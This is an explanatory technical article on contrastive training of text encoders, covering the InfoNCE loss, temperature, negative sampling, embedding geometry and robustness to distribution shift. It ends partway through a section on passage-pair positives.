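# Contrastive learning for text representations and its robustness to distribution shift

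## Text embeddings, contrastive training and distribution shift

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to map related items to nearby vectors and unrelated items to vectors further apart. When the items are texts, the network is called a text encoder, and the vector it produces for a text is called that text's embedding. Search engines compare embeddings to find documents that answer a query even when they don't share its words. Other systems use embeddings to group similar texts, sort reviews by sentiment or tell one author's writing from another's.

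People often use an encoder on text that differs from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. For example, a firm may search legal contracts with an encoder trained on web pages, and a detector of machine-written text soon has to classify output from language models released after its training ended. If the embeddings still work well after a shift, the reason may be the contrastive method, the choice of text pairs, the breadth of the data or the pretrained model underneath. Most encoders in practical use combine all four, so their effects are hard to separate.

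### From tokens to one vector

A text encoder first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The output is still one vector per token, so a last step, pooling, reduces them to a single vector whose length doesn't depend on the length of the text.

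*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder from Google that follows these steps. Its transformer has 24 layers and token vectors of 512 numbers. The encoder averages the output vectors (mean pooling), maps the average to 768 numbers with a learned linear projection, and rescales the result to length one.

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide differences between texts, since two texts can have quite differently scattered vectors and still share a mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this effect on pairs of Wikipedia texts with a score from 0 (averaging hides no difference in scatter) to 1 (it hides the largest possible difference). BERT, a widely used pretrained model from 2018, scored 0.396. Three contrastively trained encoders built on BERT scored 0.193, 0.029 and 0.018, apparently because the token vectors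 within each text had bunched together. Contrastive training tends to reduce the problem but doesn't always, since one of the eight encoders they tested scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the model it was built on.

Some encoders do not average the token vectors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built theirs on a left-to-right language model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last vector depends on the whole text, so they append an end marker and use its vector as the embedding.

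The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of matching entries, which a computer can calculate very quickly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimated that BERT would need about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences if it processed each of the roughly 50 million pairs jointly. With one embedding per sentence, the search took about five seconds. However, each embedding must already contain any information a later comparison might need.

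### What usually comes before contrastive training

Developers usually start contrastive training from a model that has already learned a good deal about language by predicting missing words. In the masked language modelling used in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't use the placeholder for all of them because the placeholder never appears when people later use the model.

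The main alternative is next-word prediction, in which the network predicts each word using only the words before it. This is the first stage in training the large language models behind chatbots. The Qwen3 encoders and EmbeddingGemma 2 both start from models trained this way, but Google's team removed the left-to-right restriction in EmbeddingGemma 2 so that every token can draw on the whole text.

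Neither exercise rewards the network for summarizing a whole text well, and BERT's vectors match human judgements of sentence similarity poorly. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two sentences are, over seven datasets. BERT's averaged token vectors reached a mean correlation of 54.8, where 100 is a perfect correlation, and the vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of every input reached 29.2. An older technique, which averages word vectors that don't change with context, did better than either, at 61.3. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, the BERT-based encoder reached 74.9. That training used an ordinary classification loss, so the gain is evidence for training on pairs but not for contrastive losses in particular.

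### Learning by matching

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to match texts that belong together. Suppose a hundred recipes are each split into an ingredient list and instructions, and the encoder has to find the instructions that go with one of the lists. After enough examples, it learns that a list with flour and yeast belongs with instructions for kneading. In each example, the list is the anchor, its own instructions are the positive, and the other ninety-nine sets of instructions are negatives. Training adjusts the network until the anchor's embedding lies closer to the positive's than to any negative's. The standard loss for this, InfoNCE, scores the probability of picking the positive.

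The cards also show how the method can fail. If every cook has distinctive handwriting, a player can win by matching the handwriting without learning anything about food. Similarly, the task rewards an encoder for recording whatever the two halves of a pair share and other pairs lack, but not for recording what differs between the halves. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal, and they commonly come from three sources.

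Self-supervised contrastive learning makes its pairs from unlabelled text alone. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) pairs two random spans from the same document. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) pairs each sentence with itself by running it through the encoder twice. The two embeddings differ slightly because of dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

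Weakly supervised contrastive learning uses pairs of texts that people produced for another purpose. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.3 billion such pairs for the E5 encoder family: Reddit posts with their comments, questions with upvoted answers, and titles with their passages. They kept about 270 million after filtering.

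In supervised contrastive learning, human or class labels determine which texts form positive and negative pairs. The supervised SimCSE model took its pairs from a dataset in which annotators had written two sentences for each given sentence, one that must be true if the given sentence is true and one that must be false. The true one served as the positive and the false one as an especially difficult negative. On the same seven similarity datasets, the self-supervised SimCSE model built on BERT averaged 76.3 and the supervised one averaged 81.6.

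Papers often use "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" loosely. Wang and colleagues apply both terms to training on their harvested pairs, and Zhang and colleagues use "unsupervised" for a stage with about 150 million pairs that a language model generated for training. But a harvested pair, such as a Reddit post and a comment under it, reflects a person's judgement that the two texts belong together, unlike a pair made by cutting a document at random. Much of the evidence about robustness comes from encoders trained on harvested or labelled pairs, so it would be a mistake to credit their results to self-supervision.

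Practical encoders mix sources of training pairs. Zhang and colleagues call it common practice to train first on a very large, noisy set of weakly supervised pairs and then on a smaller set of high-quality labelled pairs. Schechter Vera and colleagues, however, trained EmbeddingGemma 2 in its first, text-only stage almost entirely to copy the embeddings of a larger Google model, and gave the contrastive loss only a small weight.

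### What can shift

The most studied change is a new domain, meaning a new source or subject area. Reimers and Gurevych trained an encoder to rate how similar two arguments are, using social-media debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. They used labelled pairs and a non-contrastive loss. When the training data included the test topic, the encoder's ratings had a correlation of 0.741 with human ratings. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the correlation fell to 0.507. For BERT, which processed both arguments together, it fell less, from 0.748 to 0.572. This suggests that an unfamiliar topic is especially hard to compress into one vector.

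Writing style can change while the subject stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey, mentions translation systems trained on clean, conventional text and then tested on noisy posts from an internet platform. The generator, meaning the language model that produced the text, can also change. A detector trained on one model's student essays may have to classify a newer model's essays on the same assignments, with the subject and genre unchanged. In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. A move from news to a web forum changes both subject and style, and the survey's notion of a domain covers both.

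In the shifts described so far, only the texts change, but sometimes the correct labels change too. The survey's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Statisticians separate the two cases by factoring the joint probability of a text x and a label y into p(x), how common the text is, and p(y|x), how likely the label is given the text. A change in p(x) alone is called covariate shift. The survey calls a change in p(y|x) "label shift", but *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reserves that term for a change in how frequent the labels are.

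This distinction limits what any encoder can do. An encoder that receives only the words "it doesn't run" gives them the same embedding in both reviews, so a fixed classifier must give both the same label, however good the embeddings are. Fixing this requires retraining the classifier or, as the survey suggests, adding the domain name to the input, which turns the problem back into a change of inputs. In practice, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where the new inputs do not overlap with the old, the usual definition of a change in p(y|x) fails, because the old data has no labels for those inputs to compare with the new ones.

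### Measuring robustness

The strictest test is zero-shot transfer, which allows no training on the new data. Dense retrievers find documents by comparing the query's embedding with theirs. In a zero-shot test, the retriever trains on one large collection of queries and relevant documents, then searches a different collection. Izacard and colleagues note that dense retrievers often do worse in this setting than BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by matching words. BM25 is a useful baseline because it has no training domain, so its score gives some idea of how hard the new collection is.

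For classification, researchers usually freeze the encoder, train a linear probe (a simple linear classifier) on its embeddings of the old data, and then apply the probe to the new data. If the probe does poorly, the embeddings may have lost the relevant information, or they may still contain it while the probe relies on features that don't predict the label in the new data. For example, if nearly all the angry reviews in the old data concern video games, a probe can score well by detecting gaming vocabulary. It will then fail on reviews of kettles, even if the embeddings record anger.

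Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, proposed a way to separate the two causes. Their experiments concern images, but the arithmetic holds for any frozen encoder. They keep the encoder as it is, train a second probe on a small amount of labelled new data, and test it on the rest. Let A be the accuracy of the old probe on old data, B its accuracy on new data, and C the accuracy of the retrained probe on new data. Then

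A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

The left side is the total drop. Shi and colleagues call A − C the shift sensitivity and C − B the linear head bias ("linear head" is another name for the probe). The table gives an example for two encoders with invented accuracies.

| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, old probe (A) | 90 | 85 |
| New data, old probe (B) | 60 | 70 |
| New data, retrained probe (C) | 80 | 72 |
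| Total drop (A − B) | 30 | 15 |
| Linear head bias (C − B) | 20 | 2 |
| Shift sensitivity (A − C) | 10 | 13 |

Encoder 1 is fragile when judged by its bias, since a classifier trained on the old data scores 20 points lower on the new data than the embeddings allow. It is fairly robust when judged by its sensitivity, and more so than Encoder 2. Both verdicts are correct, because bias reflects where the old probe drew its line, while sensitivity reflects how well any straight line could do on the new embeddings. The gap between the two measures can be even larger in real encoders. Shi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.5 points and a bias of 39.0 for one image encoder on tissue scans. Encoder 1 is the better choice for someone with a few hundred labelled examples from the new domain, but someone with none would get 60% from it and should prefer Encoder 2.

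Shift sensitivity is hard to interpret because A and C come from different test data, and the new data may be harder. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) split the drop the same way, but replace C with the score of a model trained on the new domain from the start. They treat the gap between the old-domain score and this one as a difference in difficulty rather than a fault in the model. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts in seven language tasks, they found that a harder domain often accounts for a large drop. Encoder 1's 10 points would indicate fragility only if an encoder trained on the new domain could score above 80. The retrained probe may also score low because it had few examples to learn from, which would inflate the sensitivity too.

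Small drops in accuracy can mislead as well, since a classifier that guesses at random loses nothing when the data change. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model that goes from 80% to 75% with one that goes from 90% to 76%. The first loses far less, but the second is still more accurate on the new data. They therefore plot new accuracy against old accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a trend. They define a model's effective robustness as the amount by which its accuracy on the new data exceeds what the trend predicts from its old accuracy. Shi and colleagues use the same term for the plain drop A − B, so published figures for effective robustness may not be comparable.

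## How the contrastive loss works and how it reshapes the embedding space

Training an encoder on the matching game requires a loss function that turns each guess into a number to minimize. InfoNCE does this with a few lines of arithmetic, and its temperature setting strongly affects what the encoder learns.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of N pairs. The encoder turns all 2N texts into embeddings, and the training program computes the similarity between every anchor and every candidate. The similarities form an N-by-N table with the correct matches on the diagonal. E5's largest batches hold 32,768 pairs, which makes a table of more than a billion entries.

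The program divides every entry by the temperature and applies the softmax to each row. The softmax replaces each entry with its exponential and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so the row becomes probabilities that add up to one. An anchor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on its positive. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program averages the loss over the batch, calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the average, and moves every weight slightly to lower the average. Wang and colleagues trained E5 for 20,000 such steps.

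For anchor i, the InfoNCE loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between anchor i and candidate j, sᵢᵢ is the anchor's similarity to its own positive, and τ is the temperature. Σⱼ sums over all N candidates, including the positive, and log is the natural logarithm. SimCSE and E5 use cosine similarity. Contriever, the retriever that Izacard and colleagues trained on random spans, uses the dot product, which also grows with vector length.

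The loss depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity in a row rises by 0.3, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, so the loss stays the same.

### What the temperature does

Suppose an anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its positive and similarities of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 with three negatives. At a temperature of 0.05, the scaled similarities are 16, 12, 2 and −4. The positive gets 98.2% of the probability, and the loss is about 0.018. At a temperature of 1, the positive gets only 37.3%, and the loss is about 0.99.

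| Candidate | Cosine | Probability at τ = 0.05 | Share of push at τ = 0.05 | Probability at τ = 1 | Share of push at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 98.2% | – | 37.3% | – |
| Negative 1 | 0.6 | 1.8% | over 99.99% | 30.5% | 49% |
| Negative 2 | 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 18.5% | 30% |
| Negative 3 | −0.2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 13.7% | 22% |

The "push" on a negative is the rate at which the loss falls as that negative's similarity to the anchor falls. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that the push equals the negative's probability divided by the temperature, and that the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes. A low temperature therefore directs nearly all the push at the closest negative. Loss values at different temperatures aren't comparable, and an anchor with a small loss can still affect training.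 At a temperature of 0.05, the loss in this example is only 0.018, but the push on the negative with similarity 0.6 is 0.36, slightly stronger than the 0.31 at a temperature of 1.

Wang and Liu also tested both extremes of temperature on images. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest negative counts, and networks trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As it approaches infinity, every negative gets the same push, and the results were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss. The results became competitive when Wang and Liu applied the equal push to only the closest negatives. Concentrating training on close negatives is therefore what matters, and the softmax is just one way to do it.

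For text, Gao and colleagues varied the temperature for the supervised SimCSE model and measured the correlation with human similarity ratings on a standard development set. The correlation was 86.2 at a temperature of 0.05, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1. This is partly because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 no candidate can be more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as another. In the recipe game, with ninety-nine negatives, an encoder that placed the positive at 1 and every negative at −1 would still give the positive only 7% of the probability, so the loss would keep pushing on negatives that are already as far away as they can be.

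Very low temperatures did much less harm, and the score was still 84.9 at 0.001. The closest negative in this training set is often a contradiction that an annotator wrote, so pushing it away strongly may be fairly safe. The best temperature is different for dot products because they have no upper limit. When Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual models that had no earlier contrastive training, they got the best results at temperatures of 1 and 5.

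### Where the negatives come from

The negatives that need the least extra computation are already in the batch. The encoder has to embed every positive anyway, so each anchor can use the other N − 1 positives as its negatives. But the program must keep intermediate results for all the texts in memory until the update, which limits the batch size.

A queue avoids that limit. The program stores embeddings from earlier batches and reuses them as negatives, without passing updates back through them. However, older versions of the encoder produced these embeddings, and they go out of date if the network is changing quickly. MoCo (momentum contrast), a method from image research, therefore embeds the candidates with a second encoder that follows the first one slowly. After each step, the program updates the second encoder's weights:

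new θₖ = m·θₖ + (1 − m)·θ_q

Here θ_q and θₖ are the weights of the first and second encoders, and m is a number close to 1. Contriever uses an m of 0.9995, batches of 2,048 and a queue of 131,072 embeddings, so each embedding stays in the queue for 64 steps. If the first encoder's weights stayed fixed for those 64 steps, the gap between the two sets of weights would shrink by only about 3%.

Izacard and colleagues compared in-batch negatives with MoCo, using 4,096 negatives for each and no training on labelled queries. They tested both methods on eight datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tasks from many domains. They measured nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. In-batch negatives averaged 31.9 and MoCo 30.1, although the eight MoCo scores they list average 30.6. Each method scored higher on four datasets.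 Most of the gap comes from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where in-batch negatives scored 21.6 and MoCo 13.1. On the other seven datasets, the averages differ by about 0.2. Izacard and colleagues judged the difference small and chose MoCo because its queue can grow without a larger batch.

Wang and colleagues found a much wider gap when they trained E5. On six BEIR datasets, in-batch negatives averaged 51.6 with a batch of about 32,000, while MoCo averaged 45.5 with about 130,000 negatives. They note that MoCo is more sensitive to settings such as the temperature, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

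More negatives generally help retrieval. When Izacard and colleagues enlarged the queue in stages from 2,048 to 131,072, the average BEIR score rose, though by much more on some datasets than on others. They could change the queue without changing the batch, so this is fairly good evidence that the additional negatives themselves help. For E5, batches of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 gave average scores of 45.8, 50.2 and 51.6. A larger batch also contains more positive pairs, so those gains may not come from the negatives alone.

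SimCSE is an exception. Gao and colleagues tried batches of 64 to 512 and found that the size hardly mattered once they adjusted the learning rate. They suggest that starting from a pretrained model makes large batches unnecessary. That can't be the full explanation, because Contriever and the E5 model in these tests also started from BERT. The task may matter more, since finding one document among millions requires finer distinctions than rating the similarity of two sentences.

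Most random negatives are easy, like those at 0.1 and −0.2 in the example, and contribute almost nothing at a low temperature. Developers therefore often add hard negatives, which resemble the anchor or the positive. To fine-tune on labelled search queries, Izacard and colleagues trained one model, used it to find hard negatives, and trained a second model with them. In supervised SimCSE, using the annotators' contradictions as hard negatives raised the correlation on the development set from 84.9 to 86.2. Adding sentences that might or might not be true as further negatives lowered it to 85.3.

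### When a negative is really a paraphrase

Suppose the anchor in the worked example is "The museum is closed on Mondays", and the negative at 0.6 is "You can't visit the museum on a Monday", which belongs to another pair in the batch. This is a false negative, a text that training treats as unrelated to the anchor although it means much the same. InfoNCE doesn't distinguish it from a real negative. At a temperature of 0.05, nearly all the push from this anchor goes into separating two sentences that should be close together.

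The problem gets worse as the encoder improves. If the encoder learns to give the paraphrase a similarity of 0.8, the same as the positive, each gets half the probability. The loss rises from 0.018 to 0.69, and the push on the paraphrase grows from 0.36 to 10. At a temperature of 1, the same improvement raises the push only from 0.31 to 0.35.

Wang and Liu call this conflict the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. A low temperature separates embeddings well but breaks up groups of similar items, while a high temperature keeps those groups together but separates embeddings less. In their image experiments, a temperature of 0.07 spread the embeddings more evenly, while 0.2 left recognisable clusters. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposes adapting the temperature during training.

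*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that false negatives become more likely in large batches and narrow domains. If one text in 10,000 paraphrases the anchor, a batch of 64 will contain a false negative for fewer than 1% of anchors, but a batch of 32,768 will contain one for about 96%. In a collection of hospital notes, where many texts describe the same few conditions, paraphrases could be far more common.

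A common remedy is to drop suspected false negatives from the sum in the loss. For its medical text encoder, *MedHEB* (2026) drops a candidate if its score with the anchor exceeds the positive's by a set margin. This would miss the museum paraphrase, which scores 0.6 against the positive's 0.8. *RzenEmbed* (2025) compares each candidate with the positive and drops those above a similarity threshold. Both filters use similarity scores from the encoder being trained, so they are likely to miss paraphrases that it doesn't yet score as similar. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), which describes an encoder for online shopping, drops candidates of the same class as the positive. This doesn't depend on the encoder's scores, but it requires class labels, which self-supervised training doesn't have.

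Filtering can also leave the encoder with almost nothing to learn from an anchor. In the worked example, removing the paraphrase reduces the loss to less than one millionth. Searching for hard negatives can instead add false negatives, because the texts most similar to an anchor include its paraphrases. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) compared such methods in models that embed images as well as text. Filtering false negatives, searching for hard negatives, and building batches from similar items gave no consistent gains when used separately. A method that combined filtering and searching stayed at the baseline score of 65.1, and using all three gave the best results.

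### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that the loss pursues two goals. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together, and uniformity means that embeddings in general spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length one. Researchers usually measure them as

alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²

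uniformity = log E exp(−2 ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

Here f(x) is the embedding of text x, x⁺ is its positive, x and y are two random texts, E denotes an average, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Lower is better for both alignment and uniformity. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so positive pairs that all have a cosine of 0.8 give an alignment of 0.4. Uniformity would be −0.4 if every pair of random texts had a cosine of 0.9, and −4 if the embeddings in every pair were at right angles.

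Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives approaches infinity, InfoNCE splits into a part that depends only on the positive pairs and a part that depends only on the overall spread. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the excess loss, meaning the amount above the lowest possible value, is exactly the alignment divided by 2τ, where τ is the temperature, plus a term that is zero only for a perfectly even spread. At a temperature of 0.05, the first part is ten times the alignment, so even small disagreements within pairs raise the loss considerably.

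*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that if the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the spread term favours embeddings that vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions. Training on the loss simplified by this assumption gave almost the same results as InfoNCE.

Gao and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity while training SimCSE, measuring alignment on sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar. BERT began with good alignment and poor uniformity. Self-supervised training on dropout pairs greatly improved uniformity and kept alignment roughly steady. Training on labelled pairs also improved alignment. These results matter for explaining robustness because, in self-supervised SimCSE, much of the knowledge of which sentences are alike was already in the pretrained model, and the contrastive loss mainly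 spread the embeddings out.

### Why pretrained embeddings crowd together

BERT's poor uniformity is typical of language models. Their vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This uneven spread across directions is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found it in the word vectors at every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo.

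*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of anisotropy, including one that involves rare words. When a model learns to predict words, each training step pushes the vectors of the wrong words away from the current context. Rare words are almost always wrong, so their vectors get similar pushes and drift together. Many models use the same vectors for input and prediction, so the drift affects the input too.

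That can't be the only cause, because *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports the same crowding in models that build words from characters, in transformers trained on other kinds of data, and in untrained layers. The paper points to attention, which multiplies a query vector by a key vector to decide how much one token should draw on another. During training, queries and keys drift along a shared direction, which makes their products larger and lets a token draw mostly on a few others.

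The cone is also a simplification. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites work showing that the vectors form clusters and are spread more evenly within them, and other work that traces the effect to a few dimensions with unusually large values. Even one such dimension can give unrelated vectors a high cosine. If two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers, each number of typical size 1, have the same entry set to 50, their cosine rises from about 0 to about 0.77. The severity also varies between models. Among six recent language models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next highest.

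### How the loss spreads them out

Gao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why contrastive training widens the cone. If the rows of a matrix W are the embeddings of m texts, multiplying W by its transpose gives a table of the cosines between all the texts. The eigenvalues of this table, which are the squares of W's singular values, measure how far the embeddings extend along each of their main directions. In a narrow cone, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest.

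The spread term of the loss is always at least the average cosine in the table divided by the temperature, so lowering the term lowers an upper bound on the sum of all the cosines. If every cosine is positive, that sum is itself an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues always add up to m because each text has a cosine of 1 with itself, so if the largest one shrinks, the others must grow in total. With three texts whose pairwise cosines are all 0.9, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With pairwise cosines of 0.1, they are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9.

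This argument doesn't prove that training flattens the spectrum. Lowering the upper bound on the largest eigenvalue doesn't necessarily lower the eigenvalue itself, and the bound is loose. In the 0.9 example, the cosines add up to 8.4 while the largest eigenvalue is 2.8. The argument also assumes positive cosines, which become less common as the embeddings spread out. However, Gao and colleagues found flatter singular values after both self-supervised and supervised training, which supports the conclusion.

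Contrastive training can also spread out the embeddings of input types that it didn't include. *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) used only text pairs to fine-tune a model that handles text, images, audio and video, and the image, audio and video embeddings spread out too.

But contrastive training doesn't always produce an even spread. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) embedded each token in an encoder's vocabulary as if it were a sentence. The average similarity was 0.743 for an E5 model and 0.336 for an encoder from the company Nomic. E5's temperature of 0.01 may partly explain its high average. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, and at this temperature a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes the positive about 148 times as probable as a negative. E5 can therefore do well on its training task even if its embeddings lie in a fairly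 narrow cone. In Wang and Liu's image networks, however, lower temperatures gave a more even spread. Single tokens are also unusual input for an encoder trained on sentences and passages.

### What an even spread leaves open

Purely geometric corrections also spread embeddings out, but they work less well than contrastive training, which suggests that spreading is not all that matters. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) introduced one such correction, BERT-flow, which maps BERT's embeddings to an even Gaussian distribution. The mapping is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information. In tests by Gao and colleagues, BERT-flow raised the average correlation on the seven similarity datasets from 56.7 to 66.6, about half the improvement that self-supervised SimCSE achieved. A simpler correction called whitening reached 66.3. Both corrections flattened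 the singular values more than SimCSE did, but they moved similar sentences further apart.

Contrastive training helps much less when a classifier is trained on the frozen embeddings. Across seven classification tasks, BERT's averaged vectors reached 84.9% accuracy and self-supervised SimCSE reached 85.8%, a gain of 0.9 points, compared with nearly 20 on similarity tasks. BERT-flow and whitening both reduced accuracy. A linear classifier can rescale the directions of the embedding space, so crowding the embeddings into a narrow cone hampers it much less than it hampers cosine similarity. Higher cosine-based scores may therefore reflect better geometry more than richer features.

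Results for larger models also show that more evenly spread embeddings are not necessarily better. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which examined word vectors in Llama models, self-supervised contrastive training reduced anisotropy, while supervised contrastive training increased it. Yet the supervised models generally did best when probes tested what the vectors contained. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of evenness depends on the task.

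Wang and Liu illustrate the underlying problem with a thought experiment in which a sentence about kettles and one about tax law swap embeddings, as do their positives. The same distances remain, only between different texts, so the average loss, the alignment and the uniformity don't change, even though the kettle sentence now sits among the tax documents. Minimizing the loss alone therefore doesn't favor either arrangement. A real encoder can't rearrange texts this freely, because one network has to embed them all and pretraining has already given similar sentences similar vectors.

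The alignment term in InfoNCE does rule out some features, because it penalises disagreement within pairs, but it doesn't penalise features that both halves share. Zhao and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a loss that tests only whether the averaged embeddings of the pairs follow the right distribution. The two losses have the same ideal solution, but before training reaches it, the distribution test can favour embeddings that record style found in only one half of a pair. In experiments on artificial data, encoders trained with that test kept such style, and adding a sufficiently strong separate penalty on disagreement within pairs removed it.

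## How positive pairs are made and what each kind teaches the encoder to ignore

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for ignoring features that differ within positive pairs and for recording features that the two texts in a pair share but the negatives lack. Which features it learns to ignore or record depends on how developers make the pairs.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) includes this sentence from a passage on how zebras move: "They are generally slower than horses, but their great stamina helps them outrun predators." If its positive is a rewording by another writer, wording and style vary within the pair, and the encoder does best to ignore them. If the positive is instead the next sentence of the same article, both sentences have the same encyclopaedic style and most negatives, which come from other documents,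 do not, so encoding the style lowers the loss.

A toy model makes this more exact. Let an embedding of length one consist of a topic part and a style part, with style taking up a share w of its squared length. The cosine of two embeddings is then

(1 − w)·t + w·s

where t is the cosine between their topic parts and s the cosine between their style parts. Take a negative on the anchor's topic in an unrelated style (t = 1, s = 0). If the positive matches the anchor in both topic and style, it leads this negative by w. With w = 0 the two are tied and the loss is 0.69. With w = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.05, the positive is about 55 times as probable and the loss falls to 0.018. But if the positive is also in an unrelated style, both texts score 1 − w, and recording style doesn't help. It even does harm, because a negative on another topic that happens to match the anchor's style gains w while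 the positive loses it.

The negatives also affect what the encoder learns to ignore. If every text in a batch comes from one encyclopaedia, its house style doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives. Encoding the style then neither lowers nor raises the loss, so the style may stay in the embedding simply because pretraining put it there.

### The same sentence twice

In self-supervised SimCSE, the zebra sentence is its own positive. For each copy, dropout switches off a different random 10% of the values in the encoder's fully connected layers and attention weights. Gao and colleagues compared dropout alone with dropout plus the text edits in the table. They trained BERT on a million Wikipedia sentences and measured how well its similarity scores correlated with human ratings of the sentence pairs in the development set of the STS-B benchmark.

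| Difference between the two copies | Correlation on STS-B |
|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 82.5 |
| Cropping 10% of the sentence | 77.8 |
| Replacing one word with a synonym | 77.4 |
| Deleting one word | 75.9 |
| Deleting 30% of the words | 68.2 |
| Cropping 30% of the sentence | 63.6 |
| Replacing 15% of the words with BERT's guesses | 62.2 |
| None: no dropout | 71.1 |
| None: identical dropout masks | 43.6 |

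Every edit lowered the score, even deleting a single word. This is probably partly because edits can change a sentence's meaning. If a word predicted by BERT changes "slower than horses" to "faster than horses", training pulls two opposite claims together. Gao and colleagues also found that deleting one word improved alignment but spread the embeddings out less than dropout alone did.

In the last two rows, the two embeddings of a pair are identical, so the encoder learns nothing from matching them, yet the score is 71.1 without dropout and 43.6 with identical masks. The masks may explain the gap. They give both copies of a sentence a random pattern that no other sentence in the batch has, so the encoder can push the negatives away by amplifying the pattern's effect, whatever the words are. The dropout rate also matters, with scores of only 72.6 at 1% and 71.0 at 50%.

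Dropout pairs can't directly teach an encoder to ignore any feature of a text, because both copies contain the same words. Their topic, wording, length, punctuation and style are identical, and the encoder can use any of these to separate a sentence from the rest of the batch. The copies differ only in which internal values dropout removes, so the encoder learns not to depend on only a few of those values. If it places a sentence near its paraphrase, that is mostly due to the pretrained model. *SemCSE* (2025) instead makes its pairs from a language model's summaries of scientific abstracts, so the wording varies while the meaning stays roughly the same.

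Dropout pairs can still help with unusual text, because they can be made from sentences in that text. De la Selle (2026), in *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis*, used them to adapt Latin and Ancient Greek models to find biblical quotations and allusions in the writings of the Church Fathers. Retrieval was best after training on as few as 4,000 to 8,000 unlabelled sentences. When de la Selle added simulated handwriting-recognition errors and scribal abbreviations, an encoder retrained on the noisy text did better than one trained on clean text. Both copies in a dropout pair contain the same errors, so the pairs could not have taught the encoder that a garbled word and the correct one are equivalent. The gain more likely comes from exposure to noisy text.

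### Two passages from one document

Pairs cut from a document differ in their words. The sentence after the zebra example describes how a zebra zigzags when chased, and the two sentences share no content words.

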